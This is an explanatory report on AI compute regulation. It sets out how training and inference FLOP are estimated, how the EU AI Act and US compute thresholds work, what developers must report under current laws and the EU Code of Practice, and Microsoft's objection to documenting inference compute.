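# Whether AI Developers Should Report Inference Compute as Well as Training Compute

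## Why AI rules count the compute used in training

In AI law, a compute threshold is an amount of computation above which legal duties begin or a legal presumption applies. The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is a model "with systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. The United States had a threshold ten times higher from October 2023 to January 2025. Both thresholds count the computation used to produce a model but not the computation used to run it, which has had a growing influence on what a model can do since late 2024. People who work on AI regulation now disagree about whether developers should also report the computation used to run models, and whether it should count towards the threshold.

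### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. The parameters determine the model's output for a given input. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are about the size of a short word or part of one.

Training sets the values of a model's parameters. A computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction for each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call the long first stage, which uses broad data, pre-training. Shorter stages follow, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples. Inference means running the trained model to answer a prompt, which it does one token at a time while its parameters stay fixed.

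Training and inference both consist mainly of adding and multiplying numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and "compute" here means the total number of them. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly described the American threshold as 10^26 operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, the chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach the European threshold.

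### Estimating training compute

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of text in its training data can estimate its training compute on paper:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Running the token through the model (the forward pass) takes about two operations per parameter, essentially one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) takes about twice as many, or four. Inference needs only the forward pass.

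Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little under two thirds of the European threshold. With about 24 trillion tokens the same model would cross it.

The formula is approximate because it ignores some operations whose number grows with the length of each text, but the error is small in practice. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for these models the formula includes only the active parameters.

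Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the duration of training, and the share of peak speed they actually reach, which for language models is usually between 20% and 60%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of peak, the same cluster would finish the 70-billion-parameter example in about eleven days. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference could change whether a model very close to a threshold counts as above it, but the thresholds in use are a factor of ten apart, so either method is accurate enough to sort models into classes that wide.

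### Scaling laws

The case for regulating by training compute rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and measuring the loss, or the error in a model's predictions on text. When developers increase training compute, and increase parameters and data with it in suitable proportion, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a roughly similar fraction of the avoidable error. Nobody has derived this pattern from first principles, and it is not guaranteed to continue, but it has held well enough for developers to plan very expensive training runs around it.

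Training compute predicts a model's loss more regularly than it predicts the model's skills. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. The link between skill and danger is weaker still, because danger also depends on who has access to a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations between compute and loss, loss and capabilities, and capabilities and risk.

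The relationship between training compute and capability also changes over time. By one estimate that the legal article cites, improvements in algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. The same number of operations therefore produces a more capable model each year.

### What regulators gain from the number

Despite this loose connection, rules base legal duties on training compute largely for practical reasons. A regulator who wants to act before a model is finished has very little other information. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, but training compute can be estimated from the model size and amount of data in the developer's plans. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins, because developers budget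 for that much hardware before committing it. A rule based on training compute can therefore apply during training, for instance by requiring developers to protect the model's parameters from theft.

Outsiders can also check training compute, at least in principle. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and an outsider could estimate the total from those hours without seeing the model's design or data. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical means of confirming them. Defenders of the thresholds have a stronger case when they argue only that training compute is easier to verify than the alternatives. For example, two competent teams can test the same model for dangerous skills and reach different conclusions.

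Training compute thresholds also spare universities and most small firms, without an explicit exemption, because reaching them is expensive. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that a training run costs about $10 million at 10^25 FLOP and $104 million at 10^26. He assumed $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak and added 50% for bugs and failed runs. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with less money. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to address this by covering a model above 10^26 operations only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million.

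Heim and Koessler add that training compute is a hard measure to cheat. A developer can train a model to do well or badly on a particular test, but with a given design and method, less training compute produces a weaker model, which is presumably less dangerous. Later developments in inference cast more doubt on this reason than on any of the others.

The more careful defenders of training compute treat it as a rough guide to danger, not a measure of it. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy for risk" and want thresholds to serve only as an "initial filter". Models above the threshold would get a closer look, and evaluations would then determine what precautions their developers must take. They point to similar thresholds elsewhere in European law. The Digital Services Act, for example, places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although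 smaller platforms can also cause harm. Filters of this kind catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. A small model trained on biological data may be more worrying than a large chatbot. Critics of "regulating math" usually attack a stronger claim than the one Heim and Koessler make, but the computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that training compute is good enough even for a filter.

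### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The United States set its threshold first, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models would fall under its reporting requirements. Until the Secretary did so, the requirements would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The section gives no reason for these numbers, but 10^26 fits other proposals from the same period. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* collects proposals to set the threshold just above every model then on the market, so that the rules would cover the next generation. State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the California bill, defended the same number on those grounds. He wrote that developers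 had already tested the existing models for highly hazardous capabilities and that there was no need to cover them.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His executive order of June 2026 instead calls for classified tests of cyber capability to determine which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

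The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with the lower figure. Under Article 51(2), a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues infer that the drafters probably chose 10^25 to cover the leading models of the day. By outside estimates, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were both above that threshold in July 2024. The American order had aimed its threshold just beyond existing models.

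A developer may contest the presumption by arguing that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. The Commission may also change the threshold. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26, arguing that the original figure would soon cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

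### Thresholds and reporting duties

Much of the argument over inference compute confuses two legal devices. A threshold determines whom a rule applies to, while a reporting duty requires someone to record or disclose information, whether or not doing so has further consequences.

Executive Order 14110 used compute both to determine who had to report and as something to be reported. The threshold of 10^26 operations determined which developers had to report. They had to disclose their training activities, the ownership and protection of the model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order did not expressly require them to disclose the compute figure, but it did require owners of very large computing clusters to report their computing power. A legislature could go further and require a compute figure from every developer of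 a general-purpose model, with no threshold and no consequences for a high number.

If heavy duties depend on crossing a compute threshold, a company must be able to tell in advance whether it will cross it, and two companies doing the same thing must arrive at the same total. A figure that is only reported can be approximate and arrive after the fact, and a regulator may still learn something from it. Inference compute may therefore be worth reporting even if it is too unstable to use for a threshold. Equally, a regulator's interest in seeing the figure is a weak argument for letting it trigger safety obligations.

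### The arrival of reasoning models

In 2024, Heim and Koessler allowed that pre-training might one day matter less to a model's final abilities, but they expected any such shift to be gradual. Late that year, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and their results on hard problems tend to improve as the chain gets longer. Other methods, such as running a model many times on one problem and keeping the best attempt, have a similar effect. All of these methods use more compute for inference without changing the model's parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the finding that more compute at inference can solve problems that larger base models cannot.

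The 70-billion-parameter model in the example above has a training compute of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP however long it runs on a question, but its performance may depend a great deal on how long it runs. A threshold based on training compute does not reflect that difference. Erben and colleagues list this blurring of training and use among the main challenges for the European threshold, and add that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

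Heavy use of inference also weakens the claim that developers cannot reduce training compute without losing capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists it as one of four ways to build a frontier model while staying under a training threshold, and suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then match one trained with 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimated a much smaller gain. They put improvements made after pre-training at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, and thought it unlikely that such methods would let a model catch up with one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Every threshold regime that *Beyond Training* surveys still uses training compute as the trigger, and none attaches an obligation to inference.

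## How inference compute is counted

A law that required developers to report "inference compute" would have to define the term, because people use it for at least four quantities. Compute per token is the number of operations a model performs to read or write one token. Compute per task is the number it performs to answer one question or finish one job, however many tokens that takes. Compute for a fixed benchmark workload is the number it performs to complete a fixed set of test problems under stated settings, such as a limit on answer length. Total inference compute is all the compute that a model or a whole company uses for inference over a period such as a day or a year.

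Compute per token, compute per task and total compute can move in different directions. If a developer replaces a model with a smaller one that reasons at greater length, compute per token falls but compute per task may rise. Total compute also depends heavily on how many people use the model. A popular chatbot that drafts short emails can use more compute in a day than a specialist model that runs for an hour on each problem for a few dozen researchers.

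### Operations per token

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about a third as many operations per token as training:

inference compute per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

For the 70-billion-parameter model in the training example, that is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

In a dense model like this one, every parameter is used to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into sub-networks called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula should leave out their parameters. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Kimi therefore needs about 6.4 × 10^10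 FLOP per token, less than half as much as the 70-billion-parameter model, although it is 14 times the size. Using the total parameter count would give a figure 31 times too high.

For most commercial models, only the developer knows the number of active parameters. Epoch AI, which says it knows little about the design of closed frontier models, guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, partly because OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token. Such a guess can rank two models by size, but it is a poor basis for calculating their compute.

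### From a token to a task

Multiplying the per-token figure by the number of tokens gives the other three measures. The benchmark in this table is invented and has 500 problems.

| Measure | What the 70-billion-parameter model does | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | Processes one token | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| Per task | Writes a 1,000-token answer | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Per task | Writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning | 2.8 × 10^15 |
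| Per task | Makes 100 attempts of 20,000 tokens each | 2.8 × 10^17 |
| Fixed benchmark workload | Makes 100 such attempts at each of 500 problems | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Total over a period | Processes one trillion tokens in a day | 1.4 × 10^23 |

The three figures for a single task span a factor of 2,000, even though they are all for the same model. The benchmark figure also depends on the settings, and falls to 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP with one attempt at each problem instead of 100. A benchmark figure therefore means little without the inference budget, which is the maximum number of tokens or attempts the tester allowed. The model's training compute, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is 45,000 times even the larger benchmark figure.

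The task and benchmark figures cover only the tokens that the model generates. The model must also process the prompt, which takes about as many operations per token. Epoch AI represents ordinary use by a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. These figures are slightly above the averages of about 6,000 and 800 in a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.26 × 10^15 FLOP for such a request, nine times the figure for the output alone. Requests from coding agents, models that carry out programming jobs in many steps, average around 25,000 input tokens. With 1,000 output tokens, such a request uses 26 times as much compute as the output alone.

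Researchers don't all count the prompt in this way. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calculates compute per task by applying the two operations per parameter to output tokens only. The prompt enters the formula only through a separate term for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. This simplification makes little difference for long reasoning, the paper's subject, because the output is much longer than the prompt. But if companies counted prompts differently in their reports, two doing identical work could submit figures that differ by a factor of nine or more.

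All of these figures are for a model that keeps its intermediate results. For every token it processes, the model stores sets of numbers called keys and values in a KV cache, and it uses them to process later tokens. Without the cache, the model would have to run the entire text through its parameters again for each new token. For a request with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, it would then process about 8.5 million tokens and use 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, more than 900 times the figure with the cache.

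A service can also keep the cache from one request to the next. At each step of a job, an agent sends the model mostly the same text as before with a little added at the end, and the model needs to process only the addition. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports extremely high reuse of earlier text in agent workloads. When Epoch AI estimated what heavy users could buy with their token budgets, it assumed that 80% of input tokens were cached, and providers charge less for those. On that assumption, a coding request with 25,000 tokens in and 1,000 out leaves the model only 6,000 tokens to process. This takes about 8.4 × 10^14 FLOP, against 3.6 × 10^15 without reuse. Multiplying all the tokens on the customer's bill by the per-token figure would therefore overstate the compute more than fourfold.

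### The added cost of long contexts

The estimate of two operations per parameter leaves out attention. Each time the model processes a token, it compares that token with every earlier token in its context, the text it is currently working from, and draws information from the relevant ones. The cost of this step grows with the length of the context. Epoch AI calculates it as follows:

attention compute per token ≈ 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

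A model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has several attention heads that make their comparisons separately. For every earlier token, each head does one multiplication and one addition for each number in that token's key and value.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, 64 heads in each layer, and keys and values of 128 numbers each. Each token in the context then adds about 2.6 million FLOP to the compute needed to generate the next one. With 1,000 tokens of context, attention adds 2% to the basic estimate, and with 8,000 it adds 15%. At about 53,000 tokens, attention takes as much compute as all the parameters. At 128,000, each new token requires 4.8 × 10^11 FLOP, more than three times the basic estimate.

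For the 20,000 tokens of reasoning in the table, where the context averages about 10,000 tokens, attention adds 5.2 × 10^14 FLOP, or 19%. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use a formula with half the coefficient, which would reduce the addition to 9%. Either correction is minor if the aim is to estimate a task's compute to within an order of magnitude. For an agent with hundreds of thousands of tokens of context, attention makes up most of the compute, so a reporting form would have to specify which formula to use.

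Attention designs also differ between models. Kimi K2.6 stores its keys and values in compressed form, which greatly reduces the data chips must move while the model generates text. Epoch AI calculates that this compression makes attention take three to four times as many operations during generation. The design therefore increases the FLOP count to make the model cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a September 2026 report that the delay on long contexts grows with the square of their length for GPT-5.6 but almost in proportion to length for Claude 5. A difference this large may mean that one attention formula won't fit both models, although delay doesn't directly measure the number of operations.

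### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method for training compute works for inference too:

inference compute ≈ chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Erben and colleagues recommend this method to regulators of training compute, partly because it is simple. It is harder to apply to inference because utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach, varies far more than it does in training.

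Utilisation is often low when a model generates text, because the chips spend most of their time fetching parameters from memory. While a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel, so the chips can fetch a parameter once and use it on thousands of tokens. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chips have to fetch the parameters again for every new token.

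For a 70-billion-parameter model, reading the parameters from memory can take far longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI bases its analysis on the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA chips that can perform 7.2 × 10^17 operations per second on 4-bit numbers and read 576 terabytes per second from memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the model occupies 35 gigabytes, so the rack needs about 61 microseconds to read it and about 0.2 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. If the rack served a single user, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

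Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together, so that each read of the parameters produces a token for every user in the batch. On these figures, the two times would be equal with about 300 users. In practice the balance is harder to reach, because the chips must also read a separate KV cache for each user. Mixture-of-experts models make the imbalance worse. In a large batch, nearly every expert has at least one token to process, so the chips must read all one trillion of Kimi's parameters even though each token uses only 32 billion. Operators can also use the idle arithmetic units to process one batch of prompts while the rack generates answers for another.

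Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model that appears to share K2.6's core design. Its idealized calculations had overestimated speeds by a factor of five on average. The best fit was 65% of peak arithmetic speed for the stages that arithmetic limits, and 30% of peak memory speed for the others. The 65% figure does not apply to text generation, which memory usually limits. But a busy service that processes input as well as generating text can still use a substantial share of peak arithmetic speed overall. Epoch AI estimates that one rack could produce 400,000 output tokens per second from requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Counting both input and output, that is about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP per second excluding attention, or roughly a third of the rack's peak.

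Utilisation in inference can be below 1% or as high as in training, depending on traffic. Suppose a company's records show that 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, spent a day on inference. At 40% utilisation, the chips performed 3.5 × 10^23 operations, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model to process 2.5 trillion tokens. At 5%, they performed 4.3 × 10^22, enough for about 300 billion tokens. Without a measurement of utilisation, chip-hours give the total number of operations only to within about a factor of ten.

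Developers could measure utilisation themselves, but Erben and colleagues point out that current tools cannot measure it separately for two processes on one chip. A company that trained one model and served another on the same chips could not tell from utilisation records alone how much compute went to each.

### Lower precision and drafting

Operators often store a model's parameters with fewer bits for inference than the developer used in training. This changes the memory and time the model needs but not the number of operations in the formula. The 70-billion-parameter model performs 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token whether each parameter takes 16 bits or 4.

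Precision affects the hardware method because halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), 1.98 × 10^15 at 8 bits. A company that ran its model at 8 bits but used the 16-bit peak would report about half the true figure. When a chip handles several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format, and accept that this may overestimate the total.

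More radical designs make it less clear what should count as an operation. BitNet models store each parameter in about one bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues compare the energy that the operations consume and suggest that, for large models of this kind, the 6 in the training formula could fall to as little as 0.16. Because a BitNet model still performs a great many additions, this figure is closer to a measure of energy than to a count of operations. If developers adopted such designs widely, regulators would have to choose whether to measure energy or count operations.

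Speculative decoding speeds up text generation but increases the FLOP count. A smaller model proposes the next several tokens, and the main model checks them in a single forward pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Because the main model handles several tokens each time the chips read its parameters, the chips spend less time waiting for memory. Epoch AI estimates the speedup at about three times for generation alone and 1.6 to 2 times for a whole request.

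The main model still does the arithmetic for proposals that it rejects. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model processes five positions in each pass and produces an average of three tokens. It then uses about 2.3 × 10^11 FLOP per output token instead of 1.4 × 10^11, plus a little for the small model. An estimate based on the number of output tokens would be 40% too low. A company that counted forward passes would report two thirds fewer, even though its chips had performed more operations.

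### When inference overtakes training

To compare total inference compute with training compute, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues add the two over a model's lifetime. With attention left out, the two totals are equal when:

2 × parameters × inference tokens = 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference tokens = 3 × training tokens

The number of parameters cancels out, so the rule holds for models of any size. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model processes one trillion tokens a day, using 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, its inference compute matches its training compute after 45 days and 45 trillion tokens. A model ten times as large, with the same training data and traffic, would also take 45 days.

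The rule is only approximate. Tokens that a service retrieves from a cache shouldn't count towards the 45 trillion, and the break-even point comes sooner when contexts are long. The rule also treats training as a single pass over a body of text, but developers now run models during training to generate some of the material the models learn from.

Figures published in 2026 show how quickly large services could process 45 trillion tokens. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Google's claim that it was serving 1.2 billion tokens per second across its platforms. It also cites an estimate by Exponential View, a technology newsletter, that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in October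 that the APIs through which other companies' software uses Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens per minute. That was more than four times the rate of a year earlier.

| Source of traffic | Tokens per day | Time to reach 45 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 trillion | 45 days |
| Meta's employees | 2 trillion | About 3 weeks |
| Google's model APIs, October 2026 | 46 trillion | Just under a day |
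| All Google platforms, by May 2026 | 100 trillion | About 10 hours |
| All providers worldwide | 430 trillion | About 2.5 hours |

If the 70-billion-parameter model had handled all of Google's traffic in May, it would have used about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP a day, more than the European threshold for training. Google's real figure could be very different, because the company spreads its traffic over many models whose sizes can't be inferred from the total. Epoch AI thinks that Google's count very likely includes input tokens and that many of the requests are short ones from Google's search engine. The break-even times in the table therefore only illustrate scale, since no single model is known to have received all of that traffic.

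Counts of output tokens alone are harder still to convert into compute. Epoch AI estimates that all the NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000, a 40-fold drop on the same hardware. With input tokens included, the drop is less than threefold, from about 180 billion tokens per second to 65 billion. Improvements in software and chip design also change the relationship between tokens and compute from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

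### The share of compute that goes to inference

Some estimates start from companies' budgets and hardware instead of token counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. In 2024, research and development used more compute than inference, and most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. If that was also true of research and development in 2025, OpenAI used considerably more compute to run its models that year than in the final training runs that produced them.

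Other companies devoted a smaller share of their spending to inference. Drawing on company accounts and press reports, Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on compute for inference, or 40% of the total, and $4.1 billion on compute for research and development. It calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they come from second-hand reports and the inference figure is inferred from the company's profit margin. Two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts before going public spent a smaller share on inference, about 21% at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 5% at Z.ai in the first half. These percentages are shares of spending, and a dollar may buy fewer operations in text generation, where utilisation is low, than in training.

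Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a report from Google that inference already accounted for 60% of the energy it used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. What companies run and how much compute each task takes have changed a lot since then, so the figure is little help in estimating current shares.

The hardware method lets outsiders estimate OpenAI's inference compute, but only roughly. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the company had access to computing capacity equal to 1.74 million H100 chips, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If half of that capacity served users, and each H100 equivalent had a peak of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, inference used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a day at 10% utilisation and 6 × 10^25 at 40%. Both daily figures exceed the European training threshold.

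Anyone calculating such a total must also decide whose inference to include. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these services, but OpenAI did not pay for it, at least before 2026. Epoch AI's estimates follow each company's own accounting, and it says this choice may change the results by 10% to 25%. That is much less than the fourfold range from not knowing OpenAI's utilisation.

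## What developers must already report about compute

Most AI laws that refer to compute use it only to determine which developers they cover. The European Union also requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much compute they used in training and give regulators the figure on request. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act adds a figure for inference compute, which each developer measures on a task it chooses.

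| Instrument | Trigger | What developers must report | To whom | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or other evidence of high-impact capabilities | That the model meets the condition, with supporting information | European Commission | No separate figure |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Training compute, training time and energy consumption | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Not named, but arguably covered through energy |
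| EU Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter | Signing the Code | The Annex XI items, in a standard form | AI Office and national authorities, on request | One benchmark figure |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety information and incidents, but no compute figure | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | None |
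| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Safety information and incidents | The public and a new state office | Not part of the trigger |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | Training compute above 10^26 operations, or ownership of a very large cluster | Training activities and test results, or the cluster's computing power | Department of Commerce | None |

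### The American laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards that total. A covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, including details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to disclose the model's training compute in any of these documents, so readers can infer that it exceeds the threshold, but not by how much.

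The California law does cover some internal use of models. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. A company could comply without reporting how much compute its internal use consumes. The law also directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department could propose a definition that includes inference, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

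New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments after its passage brought it close to the California law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. The main differences are that New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and gives oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

The revoked federal order required reports on very large computing clusters. These reports would have given the government some indirect information about inference, because the same chips can train models or run them. A cluster's computing power limits the total amount of training and inference it can do, but the order did not require owners to say how they divided capacity between the two.

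### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after the developer learns that it will. The notice must include the information that shows this. Normally that is an estimate of cumulative training compute, since the amount of training compute determines whether the presumption of high-impact capabilities in Article 51 applies.

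Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of any size, except some free and open-source ones. The developer must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Point (d) covers the computational resources "used to train the model" and the training time. Point (e) covers the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", which a developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate from the computational resources used. Neither point mentions inference.

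The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left these provisions unchanged. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, lists eleven changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems and two new prohibitions. None of the eleven alters Articles 51 to 53, Annex XI or Annex XIII, and the guide states that the duties for general-purpose models still apply.

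### The documentation form

Under Annex XI, developers decide how precise their figures should be and how to measure them. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in some of that detail. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). The final Transparency Chapter of July 2025 commits signatories to documenting all the information listed in a standard form, though they may use another format.

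The *Model Documentation Form* separates what the AI Office may see from what national authorities may see. Its figures on the size of a model and the resources behind it are as follows:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
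| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days | A range, such as one to three months |
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | FLOP, to the order of magnitude |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same |
| Inference compute on a benchmark | FLOP, to two significant figures | The same |

For the inference item, developers report the "benchmarked amount of computation used for inference" and describe the computational task and hardware used for the measurement. The form's examples are generating 100,000 tokens and using 64 NVIDIA A100 chips. For the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, generating 100,000 tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, excluding attention.

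Companies that build products on someone else's model, which the Code calls downstream providers, receive the range for the number of parameters but none of the other figures in the table. The public receives none of the figures automatically. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) explains that even regulators will see an item only after the AI Office requests it, and national authorities must go through that office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the regulator's task at the time. Article 78 of the Act requires the recipients to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

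The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of their documentation but does not commit them to it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, objected that the third draft required developers to disclose little more than their contact details to the public. The final version kept the same basic arrangement. An outside researcher can therefore use the form to compare the inference compute of two models only if the developers choose to publish their answers.

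Signatories must have the documentation ready when they place a model on the EU market, update it after relevant changes, and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. This timing leaves some uncertainty about internal deployment. *Beyond Training* cites an analysis that found only narrow exceptions to the Act for AI systems that companies use internally, but adds that nobody has worked out in practice how the Act's duties apply to inference.

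### Microsoft's objection to the inference item

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, March 2025) already included the inference item, in the slightly odd phrase "computation used for inference costs". The draft placed the item under energy consumption but did not explain which part of the AI Act required it.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned five-page paper from Microsoft, asked the drafters to remove it. Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent the paper to the German economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the company's entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). The entry states that the company lobbies only in its own interest, so the paper presumably gives Microsoft's own view and not that of a client or trade association.

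Microsoft's one-sentence legal argument is that a duty to document inference compute "goes beyond the AI Act, which only concerns compute used in model development". The paper's summary also lists this duty among several items that touch on trade secrets "without clear value for regulatory outcomes".

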